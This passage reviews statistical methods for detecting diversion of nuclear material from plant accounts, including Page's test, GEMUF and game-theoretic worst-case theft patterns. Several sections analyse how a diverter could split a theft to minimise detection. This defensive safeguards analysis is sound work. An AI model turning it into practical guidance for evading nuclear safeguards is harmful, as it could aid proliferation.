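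The same report notes that this kind of test cannot detect a uniform loss in every period. None of the 24 cases included such a loss, since the longest theft lasted ten periods. When Avenhaus and colleagues later tried the power-one test on a theft that lasted all 60 periods, it detected a loss of 500 kg only about half the time.

Detection can depend heavily on having honest periods for comparison. With large flow errors, a one-sided version of the power-one test, which raises an alarm only when the residuals are too high, detected thefts that began in the first period only 10% to 72% of the time. The two-sided version also reacts when the residuals are too low, so it could detect the end of the theft, and it caught at least 99% of the same thefts.

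The workshop also tested two methods from Jack Markin of Los Alamos National Laboratory. One was a modified Page's test, in which the alarm limit changes with the number of periods. The other was the sequential probability ratio test, which compares a running total with two limits. If the total is above the upper limit, the inspector concludes that material is missing. If it is below the lower limit, the inspector concludes that nothing is missing, discards the earlier data and starts again. If it is between the two limits, the inspector waits for the next balance.

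When the flow errors were small, the modified Page's test detected 80% to 100% of the thefts and the probability ratio test detected 27% to 100%. When the flow errors were five and a half times as large, the modified Page's test detected at most 16% and the probability ratio test detected 17% to 85%. The thefts were the same in both sets of cases, so the measurement errors alone changed which test did better. An inspector who knew the loss pattern would still need to know how accurate the plant's instruments were before choosing between these two tests.

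Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared the same two tests with the original Page's test. They measured the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one. They used simulated balances to select the best tests against uniform losses and the best against an abrupt loss, and did not look for a single best test overall.

Later studies also used several loss patterns. In *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences* (1985), Emeigh, Kern and Goldman ran Page's test and power-one tests on simulated data from part of a uranium conversion process. In 1995, analysts studied eight sequential tests on the data they expected from the reprocessing plant proposed at Rokkasho, Japan.

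### When the cumulative test works well

The cumulative test's poor results at the model plant depend on the long period without recalibration. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), working at Los Alamos, judged the test more favourably in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*. They designed an accounting system for the Barnwell reprocessing plant and tested it on simulated data, because the plant was not yet operating. About 50 kg of plutonium passed through the purification section each day, and the system closed a balance every eight hours for a month.

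In one simulation, the thief took a small, equal amount in every balance from the 21st to the 63rd. The analysts plotted each balance on a Shewhart chart, a tool that factories use to spot a process going wrong. This single-balance test gave no alarm. The cumulative test raised alarms almost as soon as the theft began, and its running total levelled off at about 12 kg after the theft ended. That is about 280 grams per balance, out of the nearly 17 kg that passed through in each eight-hour balance period. A third test, which estimated the average loss per balance, also detected the theft soon after it began.

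The Los Alamos team said the cumulative test is rarely the best for any particular loss pattern but detects any loss relatively well. They therefore always included it and used its results as a cautious estimate of how well an accounting system would perform.

That remark does not hold for the Karlsruhe plant, where the cumulative test detected 50 kg in two blocks less than 10% of the time, probably because systematic error had a month to build up in one simulation and a year and a half in the other. Calibration also mattered greatly in the Los Alamos results. The cumulative test had a 25% chance of detecting a loss of 10 kg by the 24th balance with the poorer of two measurement schemes, and a 90% chance with the better one, which included regular recalibration of the instruments that measure feed and product.

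The example with the three charts illustrates the tests but does not compare them fairly. It covers a single simulated month, and the analysts set the false alarm probability separately for each sequence of balances they tested, not for the month as a whole. Avenhaus and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving all their tests the same overall false alarm probability.

A cumulative test does much better if the inspector knows which balances to add up. In *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982) examined how much this knowledge helps by simulating 25 balances of a simple process, with the false alarm probability set at 5%. Their method tested every run of consecutive balances, since a theft could begin and end anywhere, and then used a pattern-recognition program to combine the results. A sum over exactly the periods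 of the theft performed better. But an inspector who doesn't know those periods has to add up all 25 balances, so they argued that their method should be compared with this longer sum.

In one of their cases, the whole theft took place in the tenth balance and was about three times that balance's standard deviation. The pattern-recognition method detected it 53% of the time. By the formula for a test on a normally distributed sum, a test on the tenth balance alone would detect it about 91% of the time, and a test on the sum of all 25 about 7%. The method therefore recovered much, but far from all, of the sensitivity lost by not knowing when the theft took place.

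Whether adding up balances helps against a slow theft also depends on how their errors are related. Bowen (1982) studied this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting*. The Commission required plants to test each period's balance separately. Bowen simulated that test and three others that used the running total, alone or with the latest balance.

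The tests that used the running total were considerably better at detecting small continual losses when the errors of successive balances tended to have opposite signs. When the errors tended to have the same sign, the required single-period test detected such losses noticeably more often than the joint test of the balance and the running total that Bowen was mainly evaluating. The required test also had a substantially higher false alarm rate in every case, so part of its advantage may come from a lower alarm threshold.

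Bowen thought errors of the same sign were probably unrealistic in nuclear accounting, and errors in a shared stock measurement do push neighbouring balances in opposite directions. But in the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues, calibration errors outweigh this effect. The correlations there are positive, at 0.13 between neighbouring balances and 0.41 between balances further apart, so the case Bowen doubted applies to that plant. An inspector would have to find out which case fits a given plant before relying on either result.

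### What the simulations assume

Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the operator reports honest data. They call this a very important point, because in practice inspectors have to verify the data. Their results therefore apply only to a diverter who keeps accurate records. A diverter who falsifies the records can make the balances look normal, and then no test on those balances will reveal the theft.

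In the simulations, the inspector also knows exactly how large the measurement errors tend to be. The analyst chooses the size of the random and systematic errors, generates the data from them, and uses the same figures to calculate the residuals and set the alarm limits. A real inspector has to estimate these figures, and the tests on residuals depend on them most. Those tests therefore reached detection probabilities of 98% and more under favourable conditions.

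The model plant also runs more smoothly than a real one, because its stocks stay constant and the operator measures all the material. The workshop's plant had about 30 kg of plutonium in columns, evaporators and other equipment that the operator did not measure, and the analysts assumed that the amount in the columns never changed when they compared the tests. Gupta therefore describes the results as the highest sensitivity one could expect. If the unmeasured 30 kg varied by 10%, the balance would change by 3 kg without any theft, while the standard deviation of a whole balance in the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues is only 4 kg.

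Finally, the analysts chose the loss patterns. Avenhaus and colleagues used an agreed list because there was no accepted way to calculate the worst pattern when both detection probability and detection time matter. The simulated diverter followed that list whichever test was in use. A real diverter who knew the inspector's test could pick the pattern that test was least likely to detect.

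## What should a violator choose, and what can an inspector guarantee?

A violator who wants the lowest chance of detection should take the most material in the periods whose measurement errors add most to the error in the total of all the material balances. If all periods are alike, the violator should take the same amount in each. Against this pattern, an inspector can do no better than test that total once. Avenhaus and Jaech published this result in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981). The result holds if the inspector cares only whether an alarm comes by the end of the reference time, not when.

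### The game

Zerrweck (1984), in *Bewertung von Test- und Schätzverfahren zur Entdeckung von Materialverlusten*, pointed out that a violator may know the test in advance, while the inspector does not know the loss pattern. The inspector should therefore judge a test by its guaranteed detection probability, which is its detection probability against the worst-case loss pattern.

This makes the choice of test a game. The violator divides a fixed total M into nonnegative amounts m₁, m₂, … mₙ for the n periods. The inspector can pick any test with a given false alarm probability, such as 5%.

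*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) showed that this particular problem can be solved without knowing how much an undetected diversion would harm the inspector, or other such values. Critics had objected to game theory because nobody can supply these numbers. Once the false alarm probability is fixed and a diversion is under way, each side's expected result depends only on the detection probability. The inspector therefore wants to maximize that probability and the violator wants to minimize it, whatever values they place on the outcomes.

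### Why the overall balance gives the best guarantee

Suppose the inspector adds up all n balances and tests only the sum. Let s be the standard deviation of this sum and let z be the alarm limit in standard deviations, which is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm probability. A theft of M shifts the sum by M, however the violator divides it. The detection probability is therefore

Φ(M/s − z)

for every pattern, so the inspector can guarantee at least this much.

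No test can guarantee more, even if the inspector has the unrealistic advantage of knowing the violator's pattern. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test for a known pattern. If the errors are independent and the balance for period i has variance σᵢ², this test gives that balance the weight mᵢ/σᵢ². If the violator takes an amount proportional to σᵢ² in each period, all the weights are equal and the best test is the plain sum, which detects this pattern with probability Φ(M/s − z).

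The argument also works when errors are correlated, but it then needs the covariance matrix C. This is a table with a row and a column for each period. Its diagonal holds the variances of the balances, and the other entries show how strongly the errors of two periods move together. For a known pattern m, the best test uses the weighted sum m′C⁻¹x, where x stands for the list of balances, and its detection probability is

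Φ(√(m′C⁻¹m) − z)

The violator wants to make m′C⁻¹m as small as possible while the amounts still add up to M. Avenhaus solved this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual method for finding a minimum under a constraint. At the minimum,

2C⁻¹m = λ1, so m = (λ/2) × C1

where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying C by a column of ones adds up each of its rows, so the worst pattern is proportional to the row sums of the covariance matrix. All the row sums together make s², the variance of the total. The amount for period i is therefore

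mᵢ = M × (sum of row i) / s²

With this pattern, the best test's m′C⁻¹x becomes (M/s²) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ), which is again the overall balance, multiplied by a constant. The square root becomes M/s, so the detection probability is again Φ(M/s − z).

Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. An inspector who uses the overall test therefore loses nothing by announcing it, since the violator cannot use that knowledge to lower the detection probability. The inspector also could not raise that probability by learning that the violator uses the worst pattern.

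A small example shows why the violator should take more material when measurements are less precise. Suppose the material balances for two periods have independent errors, with standard deviations of 1 kg and 3 kg, and the violator wants 10 kg. The variances are 1 and 9, so the pattern that is hardest to detect takes 1 kg in the first period and 9 kg in the second. The sum of the two balances has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 kg, and the detection probability is 0.935. If the violator took 5 kg in each period and the inspector knew it, the best test would put most of the weight on the more precise balance and detect the theft with a probability above 0.999.

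At a plant that runs steadily, a violator hardly needs the formula, because it prescribes taking nearly the same amount in every period. Errors in the stock measurements between periods cancel in the row sums, leaving mainly errors in measuring flows, which are the same in every period. Only the first and last row sums are larger, because the errors in the first and last stock measurements don't cancel. Zerrweck calculated the pattern for a reprocessing plant that closes a balance on each of the year's 200 working days. The violator would take about 1.1 times as much on the first and last days as on each of the others.

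### Two periods at the model plant

Avenhaus and colleagues worked out the case of two five-day periods at their model reprocessing plant. Each balance has a variance of 16.02 kg² and the covariance between them is 2.135 kg², so the matrix is

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 16.02 | 2.135 | 18.16 |
| Period 2 | 2.135 | 16.02 | 18.16 |

The row sums are equal, so the worst pattern is an even split. Together they make 36.3, and the standard deviation of the overall balance is √36.3 = 6.03 kg. For a loss of 19.89 kg,

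Φ(19.89/6.03 − 1.645) = Φ(1.65) = 0.95

The inspector can therefore guarantee a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 19.89 kg over two periods, or about 13.2 kg over one. With more periods, a violator can take a larger total at the same risk of detection, but in this example the amount per period falls from 13.2 to about 9.9 kg.

The test on residuals has only an 88% chance of detecting a theft split evenly between the periods. Its guaranteed chance of detection is therefore lower than the overall test's, even though it is better at detecting a theft in the second period alone.

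### A guarantee can be very weak

The best possible guarantee may still be of little use. At the plant that Zerrweck studied, s is 103 kg for a year without recalibration. The guaranteed detection probability is then about 11% for a loss of 40 kg and 5.9% for a loss of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. An inspector who ignored the accounts and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would detect the 8 kg loss almost as often. The guaranteed probability reaches 95% only when the loss is 338 kg.

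Zerrweck proved that, against the worst pattern, no other procedure using the same data and the same false alarm probability can detect a violation with higher probability than the overall test. This includes the filters, tests after every period and batteries of tests that analysts had proposed. Any procedure, however complicated, sorts the possible sequences of balances into those that lead to an alarm and those that do not, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma covers every such division. Closing the balance more often does not help either, because s depends on the errors in the total, not on the number of parts into which the inspector divides it.

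Zerrweck concluded that much of the research had addressed the wrong problem. In his view, inspectors at such a plant did not yet have to choose between fast detection and a high probability of detection, because they could not detect the worst pattern at all. His argument is sound for that pattern, but inspectors have reason to care about the others too. A theft of 40 kg in a single day is about 13 standard deviations of a daily balance, so the single-balance test would almost certainly detect it, whereas the overall test would miss it 89% of the time.

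The guarantee improves if the inspector can rule out some patterns by other means. Zerrweck proposed a "clean" interval at the start, in which extra measurements and surveillance make sure nothing goes missing. The balances from that interval show the systematic error, which the inspector can subtract from later balances.

The gain could be large in the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues. If the inspector could be sure that nothing was taken in the first ten of the 60 periods, and used them to correct the sum of the other fifty, the standard deviation of that sum would fall from about 129 kg to about 20 kg. The inspector could then guarantee a 79% chance of detecting 50 kg taken in those fifty periods, instead of 10%. This assumes that the systematic error stays constant for all 60 periods. Zerrweck noted that the gain would be smaller if systematic errors lasted only a short time.

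### A violator who takes everything at once

Some violators may have only one opportunity, or may prefer to run the risk once. They can still hide the date by choosing the period at random. Avenhaus analysed this case by letting the violator take all of M in period i with probability qᵢ.

If the inspector may use only weighted sums of the balances, the overall balance again gives the best guarantee. The violator's best probabilities are proportional to the row sums, so on average the violator takes as much in each period as in the worst spread-out pattern.

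However, the inspector can also use tests other than weighted sums, such as the single-balance test. Simulations reported by Avenhaus did not confirm the same probabilities when the inspector could use the best test of any kind. In the twelve-month example, the single-balance test is almost certain to catch a theft confined to one month, while the inspector can guarantee a detection probability of only 0.53 against all patterns. A violator who has to act all at once therefore loses most of the protection that measurement error offers.

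### Splitting in space

The title of the 1981 paper refers to subdividing balances in time "and/or space". A large plant can have a separate balance for each of its areas, and a violator can take a little from every area instead of a little every month. The proof covers both cases because it assumes only a list of balances with normally distributed errors, a known covariance matrix and a fixed total loss. The balances can be in any order, and they can cover twelve months, twelve areas, or every combination of month and area.

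When material moves from area A to area B, the same measurement counts as a shipment in A's balance and a receipt in B's, so an error in it cancels when the inspector adds the two balances. An error in measuring the stock between two months cancels in the same way when the inspector adds the balances for those months.

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 kg for the feed into area A, 3 kg for the transfer from A to B, and 1 kg for the product that leaves B, and ignore the stocks. The variance is 4 + 9 = 13 for area A and 9 + 1 = 10 for area B, and the covariance is −9. The rows of the covariance matrix sum to 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 9 = 1, so in the worst pattern the violator takes four fifths of the total from A. The balance for the whole plant has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2 kg. A test on this balance detects a loss of about 7.4 kg with 95% probability, wherever in the plant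 it occurs. A test on area A alone reaches that probability only when the loss is about 11.9 kg, even if the violator takes everything from A.

An inspector can add up twelve areas as soon as all of them have closed their balances for the same period, whereas adding up twelve months means waiting for the twelfth. But a total across areas hides where the material went missing, and it requires one inspector to have the accounts of every area.

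### The overall test may come too late

A violator at the model plant who takes everything in the first week is no less likely to be detected by the overall test than one who follows any other pattern, but the test cannot raise an alarm until about 18 months later. A state may need only one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into weapon components.

An inspector who wants to detect a theft sooner can check the running total after every period. Avenhaus and colleagues proved that this version of the cumulative test is weakest against a violator who takes everything in the last period. Each running total includes only what the violator has taken so far, so postponing part of the theft lowers the earlier totals and leaves the final one unchanged. Postponement can therefore prevent an alarm but never cause one.

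The extra checks also raise the limits. In the two-period case, the limit for a single test at the end is 1.645 standard deviations, or 9.9 kg. If the inspector also checks after the first period, and both checks have the same false alarm probability, that probability can be only 3.2% per check. This raises the limit for the final total to about 11.2 kg. The table shows the result for a loss of 19.89 kg. Avenhaus and colleagues give the last two figures in the right-hand column, and the rest follow from their limits and standard deviations.

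| Loss pattern | One test at the end | Running total: alarm after period 1 | Running total: alarm by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in period 1 | 95% | 99.9% | at least 99.9% |
| Half in each period | 95% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Everything in period 2 | 95% | 3% | 92.6% |

The guarantee falls from 95% to 92.6%. Many inspectors would accept that in return for being almost certain to catch an early theft as soon as the first period ends, and having a 74% chance of catching an evenly split theft when only half the material is gone.

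If only detection probability matters, however, the inspector should not accept it. A violator who knows the test will wait, and the early checks then only raise the limit for the final one. Avenhaus and colleagues found that the best set of limits assigns all the permitted false alarms to the last check, which turns the procedure back into the overall test. Their proof assumes a loss large enough for the overall test to detect at least half the time.

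The late theft is the worst pattern only in terms of the chance that it is ever detected. If the running total catches it, the alarm comes at the end of the same period, when the material may still be recoverable. A violator who fears any detection should wait until the end, but one who needs only a few undisturbed weeks may do better with another pattern. The inspector must therefore decide how useful a late alarm is before calling any pattern the worst.

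### Putting a value on time

Avenhaus tried to build that decision into the game. In his sequential version, both sides' results depend on the period in which the alarm comes, and the inspector loses most if no alarm comes at all. The stakes then no longer drop out, because the two sides may value an early alarm differently, and one side's gain no longer simply equals the other's loss. Avenhaus found no general solution, even for two periods.

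He reported numerical results for two periods, with a separate test on each MUF residual. The violator's best split depended strongly on how much worse early detection was than late detection, but the overall detection probability hardly changed. That probability was also nearly the same for abrupt and protracted diversion, although the inspector had to divide the false alarms between the periods quite differently. If this held more widely, an inspector could choose a reasonable test without knowing the violator's preferences, but two periods are too few to show that it does.

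In an earlier study, *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) examined how often the inspector should close the balance. They assumed that the inspector tests each period's residual separately and sets the limits optimally. They proved that a single period covering the whole reference time always gives a higher guaranteed detection probability than several periods. Under simple assumptions, the guaranteed detection probability falls towards the false alarm probability as the number of periods grows without limit.

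Avenhaus and Frick also calculated that the expected detection time first fell and then rose as the number of periods increased, because more frequent balances allow an earlier alarm but make each test less likely to give one. They advised inspectors to decide on the lowest acceptable detection probability first and then close the balance as often as that minimum allows.

A theft that nobody detects has no detection time, so Avenhaus and Frick tried two ways of handling such thefts in their measure of time. One was to count an undetected theft as detected one period after the end, and the other was to average only over detected thefts. The first method gives an arbitrary figure, and a test can score well on the second while missing most thefts.

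By 1982 Avenhaus considered the problem solved if detection probability was the only aim, but not if timeliness also mattered. The only recent official statement he could find on the balance between the two was from Shea, Brach and Ulvila, who wrote in 1981 that the IAEA never gives timeliness the same importance as sensitivity. Avenhaus wanted politicians, safeguards authorities and plant operators to say how much they valued early detection, since statistics could not determine this.

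### Deadlines and patience

The model assumes that the violator can use the whole reference time and has no reason to hurry. A state that wants a weapon by a certain date cannot spread the theft over a year and a half or wait until the last week. A deadline leaves the violator fewer patterns to choose from, so an inspector who knows about it can do at least as well as if there were no deadline.

In the model plant, the guaranteed probability of detecting 50 kg over all 60 periods is about 9%. If the violator had to finish within the first six periods, the inspector could test the sum of those six balances, which has a standard deviation of about 16 kg, compared with 154 kg for all 60. The guaranteed probability would rise to about 94%, and the alarm would come after 30 working days. An inspector who does not know the deadline or when the theft begins would have to test many such intervals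 and could not guarantee as high a probability.

The guarantee also covers only a loss of M within one reference time, so a patient violator who needs no more than M in total can exploit this limit by spreading the theft over two reference times. In the twelve-month example, taking the same 6 units evenly over two years instead of one lowers the chance of an alarm from 53% to 39%, even though the inspector tests the overall balance twice.

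## Can an inspector cover both patterns by combining tests?

An inspector can run two tests on the same accounts, one suited to sudden thefts and one to slow ones, and raise an alarm if either test does. This works fairly well, but each test adds false alarms. To keep the total number of false alarms at an honest plant unchanged, the inspector has to require stronger evidence before either test raises an alarm, so each test detects its own kind of theft less often.

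### Sharing out the false alarms

In the twelve-month example, the thief takes 6 units either in one month or evenly over the year, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The single-balance test and the cumulative test each have a limit set to give that 5% chance when the test is used alone. An inspector who ran both tests with those limits would have about a 9% chance of a false alarm.

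The simplest remedy is to give each test 2.5%. For the single-balance test, the inspector now needs

(1 − a)¹² = 0.975, so 1 − a = 0.9979

which raises the monthly limit from 2.63 to 2.86. A balance that contains the whole theft averages 6 and stays below this limit only if its error is lower than −3.14. The detection probability for the sudden theft is therefore still 0.999.

For the cumulative test, the limit rises from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations of the annual sum, or from 5.70 to 6.79. The detection probability becomes

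Φ((6 − 6.79)/3.46) = Φ(−0.23) = 0.41

instead of 0.53. The two tests together do slightly better against the steady theft, with a probability of about 0.44, because a single month sometimes exceeds 2.86 in a year whose total stays below 6.79. On its own, the stricter single-balance test would detect the steady theft about 10% of the time. It adds only three percentage points because an unusually high month also raises the total, so in most of those years the cumulative test gives an alarm too.

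False alarms also overlap, though less often, so the pair's false alarm probability is about 4.7% rather than 5%. If the inspector lowers both limits until that probability reaches 5%, the chance of detecting the steady theft rises to about 0.45. The table shows results without this adjustment, for a theft of 6 units split equally over a given number of months.

| Months with theft | Single-balance test alone (5%) | Cumulative test alone (5%) | Both tests (2.5% each) |
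|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

For thefts lasting three or four months, the pair does slightly better than either test alone, even though each test has a stricter alarm threshold when used in the pair. Against a four-month theft, its probability of detection is still well below the 0.91 that an inspector could reach by knowing the months in advance.

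The split can be unequal. The single-balance test detects the sudden theft easily, so the inspector could give it 1% and the cumulative test 4%. Together, the tests would then detect the steady theft with a probability of about 0.50 and the sudden one with 0.998. The main drawback is that the probability of detecting a two-month theft would drop from 0.85 to 0.79.

Combining tests also weakens the guarantee. The cumulative test alone guarantees a detection probability of 0.53 against every pattern, while the equal split can guarantee no more than 0.44, because a thief who knows about the split can choose the steady theft.

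Some analysts wanted to run every available test at once. Avenhaus and colleagues rejected this because the false alarm probability would grow too high. It grows more slowly when the tests overlap. The method of Argentesi and colleagues tests every run of consecutive balances, which makes 325 tests for 25 balances. They found that this added fewer false alarms than one might expect, because the runs share many of the same balances.

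Avenhaus and colleagues suggested a different pair of tests instead, in which the test for constant losses could be a single test on the total of all 60 balances. If an inspector at their model plant cut this test's false alarm probability from 5% to 2.5%, leaving the rest for the second test, its chance of detecting an evenly spread loss of 500 kg would fall from about 95% to 90%.

### How the IAEA divides the task

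The IAEA's inspection goal has two components, which correspond roughly to the two patterns. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2017) describes them. The quantity component covers the inspection work needed to conclude that a state has not diverted a significant quantity over the material balance period, usually a year. The timeliness component covers the periodic inspections needed to conclude that no abrupt diversion took place during the calendar year.

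A test on the yearly total suits the first component, and frequent tests on single balances suit the second. In practice the agency puts more weight on quantity, because it matters more for concluding that nothing is missing. An inspector with the same priority would assign more of the allowed false alarm rate to the cumulative test, as in the 4% and 1% split above.

The agency used to publish how often it attained the two components. Its figures for 2000 cover 276 facilities that held material a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation. Inspectors fully attained the quantity component at 88% of these facilities and the timeliness component at 85%. The percentages measure how often inspectors completed the required activities, not how likely a statistical test was to detect a loss. By 2015 the agency's annual implementation report no longer included such figures.

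### Programs that run several tests

The Karlsruhe research centre built the combined approach into a computer program, described in *PROSA* (Beedgen and Bicking, 1987). The first version applied three tests to the same sequence of balances: the cumulative test on the raw balances, and Page's test and the power-one test on the MUF residuals.

Beedgen (1987), in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, reported that the power-one test added little because it uses mostly the same sums as Page's test. Some thefts escaped both Page's test and the cumulative test. At a model plant that reprocesses 500 tonnes of fuel a year, the cumulative test had about an 11% chance of detecting 30 kg taken in the last of 23 periods. Beedgen simulated one such theft, and a new test called GEMUF detected it when the cumulative test did not. Beedgen planned to replace the power-one test with GEMUF, though one simulation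 is not enough to estimate how often GEMUF would detect thefts that the cumulative test misses. *PROSA Version 4.0 Manual* (Bicking, Golly and colleagues, 1991) lists GEMUF as the third test.

PROSA sets its limits by simulating a plant with no diversion many times. In the manual's sample run, the user requests a false alarm probability of 5%, and the program adjusts Page's test and GEMUF separately until their false alarm rates are 5% and 5.5%. The chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm is probably higher than either figure, and the cumulative test adds false alarms of its own. An inspector who wants 5% for the whole set would have to set a probability below 5% for each test.

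Adding a second test also does not protect against wrong assumptions about measurement error. Beedgen simulated an honest plant whose input measurements had random and systematic errors of 1% each, then analysed the results as if the errors were 0.3%. Both the cumulative test and Page's test gave false alarms, but neither did when the analysis used the correct figure. Beedgen (1986), in *The Influence of Different Measurement Structures on NRTA Test Procedures*, compared three tests under several error models and found that the choice of tests also depends on these errors.

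An inspector can also run Page's test twice on the same residuals, once with a small k and once with a large one, each with its own alarm limit. Sandia National Laboratories describes this in the documentation for MAPIT, its program for analysing material balances. The test with the large k acts much like a single-balance test, so this pair resembles the pair in the table above. As of version 1.4.6, MAPIT's graphical interface does not let the user change k, so anyone who wants two values has to write code.

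Burr and Hamada (2014) used a joint CUSUM test to examine how well tests on residuals work when the inspector's figures for measurement error are wrong, a question that Avenhaus and colleagues had left open. They compared the usual MUF residuals, which depend on those figures, with residuals from smoothing the sequence of balances, which do not. The usual residuals gave better results when the figures were correct. They were also robust to modest errors in the figures across a large number of idealised plants, but not necessarily at any particular plant.

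### Estimating the pattern from the data

GEMUF, short for "geschätzter MUF" (estimated MUF), is a single test designed to adapt to the loss pattern. Seifert (1987), in *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy*, started from the best test for a known pattern and replaced the amounts taken, which the inspector does not know, with estimates from the balances.

The simplest version takes each balance as the estimate of that period's loss. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the weighted sum for the twelve-month example becomes a sum of squares:

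x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₂²

Squaring gives large, isolated losses more weight. Apart from measurement error, the sudden theft adds 6² = 36 to this sum, while the steady theft adds 12 × 0.5² = 3. Without any theft, the sum averages 12, and the limit for a 5% false alarm probability is 21. This test would detect the sudden theft with a probability of about 0.99 and the steady one with a probability of only about 0.15.

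A single balance is correct on average as an estimate of the loss, but it scatters widely. Averaging neighbouring balances reduces the scatter, but it also smears an isolated theft over several periods. Seifert tried five versions and preferred one that gives the current balance three times the weight of its neighbours:

estimated loss in period i = (MUFᵢ₋₂ + MUFᵢ₋₁ + 3 × MUFᵢ + MUFᵢ₊₁ + MUFᵢ₊₂) / 7

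Near the beginning and end of the sequence, the test uses the balances it has.

Seifert compared the tests at essentially the same model plant as Avenhaus and colleagues, again without recalibration, but with 20 balance periods of 15 working days. Each test had a 5% false alarm probability. The comparison included a "corrected" Page's test from an Australian study, which uses the raw balances and reacts only to the start of a loss. The table shows detection probabilities in percent, given as a range where the timing of the theft affected the result.

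| Loss | Cumulative test | Page's test, residuals | Corrected Page's test | GEMUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg in two blocks of four periods | 8–12 | 44–97 | 71–99.8 | 96–99 |
| 40 kg over 13 consecutive periods | 8–16 | 60–98 | 7–99 | 68–91 |
| 40 kg in four separate periods | 8–49 | 26–90 | 24–95 | 71–93 |
| 100 kg over all 20 periods | 30 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| 300 kg over all 20 periods | 96 | 44 | 73 | 83 |

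GEMUF detected every pattern of 40 kg theft with a probability of at least 68%, while each of the other three tests missed at least one pattern more than half the time. The average detection probability over all the 40 kg cases and the 100 kg case was 81% for GEMUF, 66% for Page's test, 63% for the corrected version and 16% for the cumulative test.

GEMUF falls well short of the best possible detection rate for some patterns, although Seifert describes its results in the abstract as very close to the best possible for every pattern. When the thief took 40 kg over 13 periods, with a few honest periods before and after, GEMUF detected the theft 68% of the time. The Neyman-Pearson formula, applied to Seifert's error figures, gives about 98% for an inspector who knows the pattern. For 100 kg spread over all 20 periods, the best possible rate is about 30%. The cumulative test reaches that rate,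 but GEMUF reaches less than half of it.

GEMUF is therefore not the best test against every pattern, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no test can be. The lemma does allow a test that does fairly well against most patterns, and GEMUF comes close to that. How good a compromise it is depends on which patterns the inspector expects. Only one of the ten patterns behind its 81% average was an even loss over the whole period, and a thief who knew that the inspector relied on GEMUF could choose exactly that pattern.

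GEMUF's alarms do not always come early. When 50 kg was stolen in two blocks, GEMUF had a better than even chance of giving an alarm as the first block began. When the theft was spread over the first 13 periods, GEMUF reacted only after it had ended, nearly 200 working days after the start. Seifert thought one test would hardly be enough, and named GEMUF, the corrected Page's test and the cumulative test as the most suitable.

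### Thefts that cross the end of the year

Tests on yearly totals are less likely to detect a theft that is split across two calendar years. In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) looked for a remedy, using the example of a theft equal to 3.3 standard deviations of the yearly balance. The yearly test detects this theft with probability 0.95 if it falls within one calendar year, but only 0.75 if the thief spreads it evenly from July to the following June.

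Page's test can carry its sum over from one year to the next. Burr and colleagues set it to give one false alarm every 20 years on average, with k = 0.5. In their simulations, it detected the July-to-June theft with probability 0.79 and the same amount taken in a single period with probability 0.99. It detected half that amount taken in a single period with probability 0.96, compared with 0.50 for the yearly test.

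They then combined the continuing Page's test with the yearly total, keeping the overall false alarm probability at 5% a year. The combined test detected the July-to-June theft with a probability of 0.88. The paper gives the probability for Page's test alone as 0.79 in one place and 0.89 in another, so it is unclear whether adding the yearly total helped. It should help more with a theft that fits the calendar year.

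An inspector who knew that the theft would last twelve months could do better by adding up each run of twelve consecutive months. This moving total, known as a scan statistic, detected the theft with a probability of 0.95 whichever month it began. A real inspector would not know the duration and would have to test runs of many lengths.

### What process monitoring adds

These combinations all reuse the same balances. Process monitoring adds other data, such as the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank, which the plant operator already records to run the process. Burr and colleagues treat each tank as its own small balance area and compare its readings with a prediction.

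A loss from a tank is easiest to detect while the tank is neither filling nor emptying, because the inspector then compares two readings from the same instrument and much of the systematic error cancels. During a transfer, the readings come from two different tanks.

Predictions can also help inspectors check waste. After a plant dissolves chopped fuel rods, some plutonium remains in the empty metal casings. A model can predict how much from the temperature, the acid concentration and the time in the dissolver. An operator could divert plutonium by deliberately leaving some fuel undissolved and recovering the plutonium from the waste. Because the casings should contain very little plutonium, even a modest excess would stand out against a good prediction.

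Burr and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data from a plant with 13 vessels. The data gave 14 sequences of daily residuals, one for each vessel and one for the overall balance. The standard deviation was about 0.70 units for the overall balance and 0.04 for the input vessel. A loss of 0.12 units from the input vessel is therefore three standard deviations in that vessel's sequence, but less than a fifth of a standard deviation in the overall balance.

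The inspector still has to combine the 14 sequences. Burr and colleagues ran Page's test on each and compared two ways of merging the results. An alarm based on the highest of the 14 values worked better when the whole loss came from the input, while one based on their average worked better when the thief took a little from every vessel. Splitting a theft across places creates the same conflict as splitting it over time. Burr and colleagues write that testing the overall balance alone can still be better against a theft spread over many tanks and many periods.

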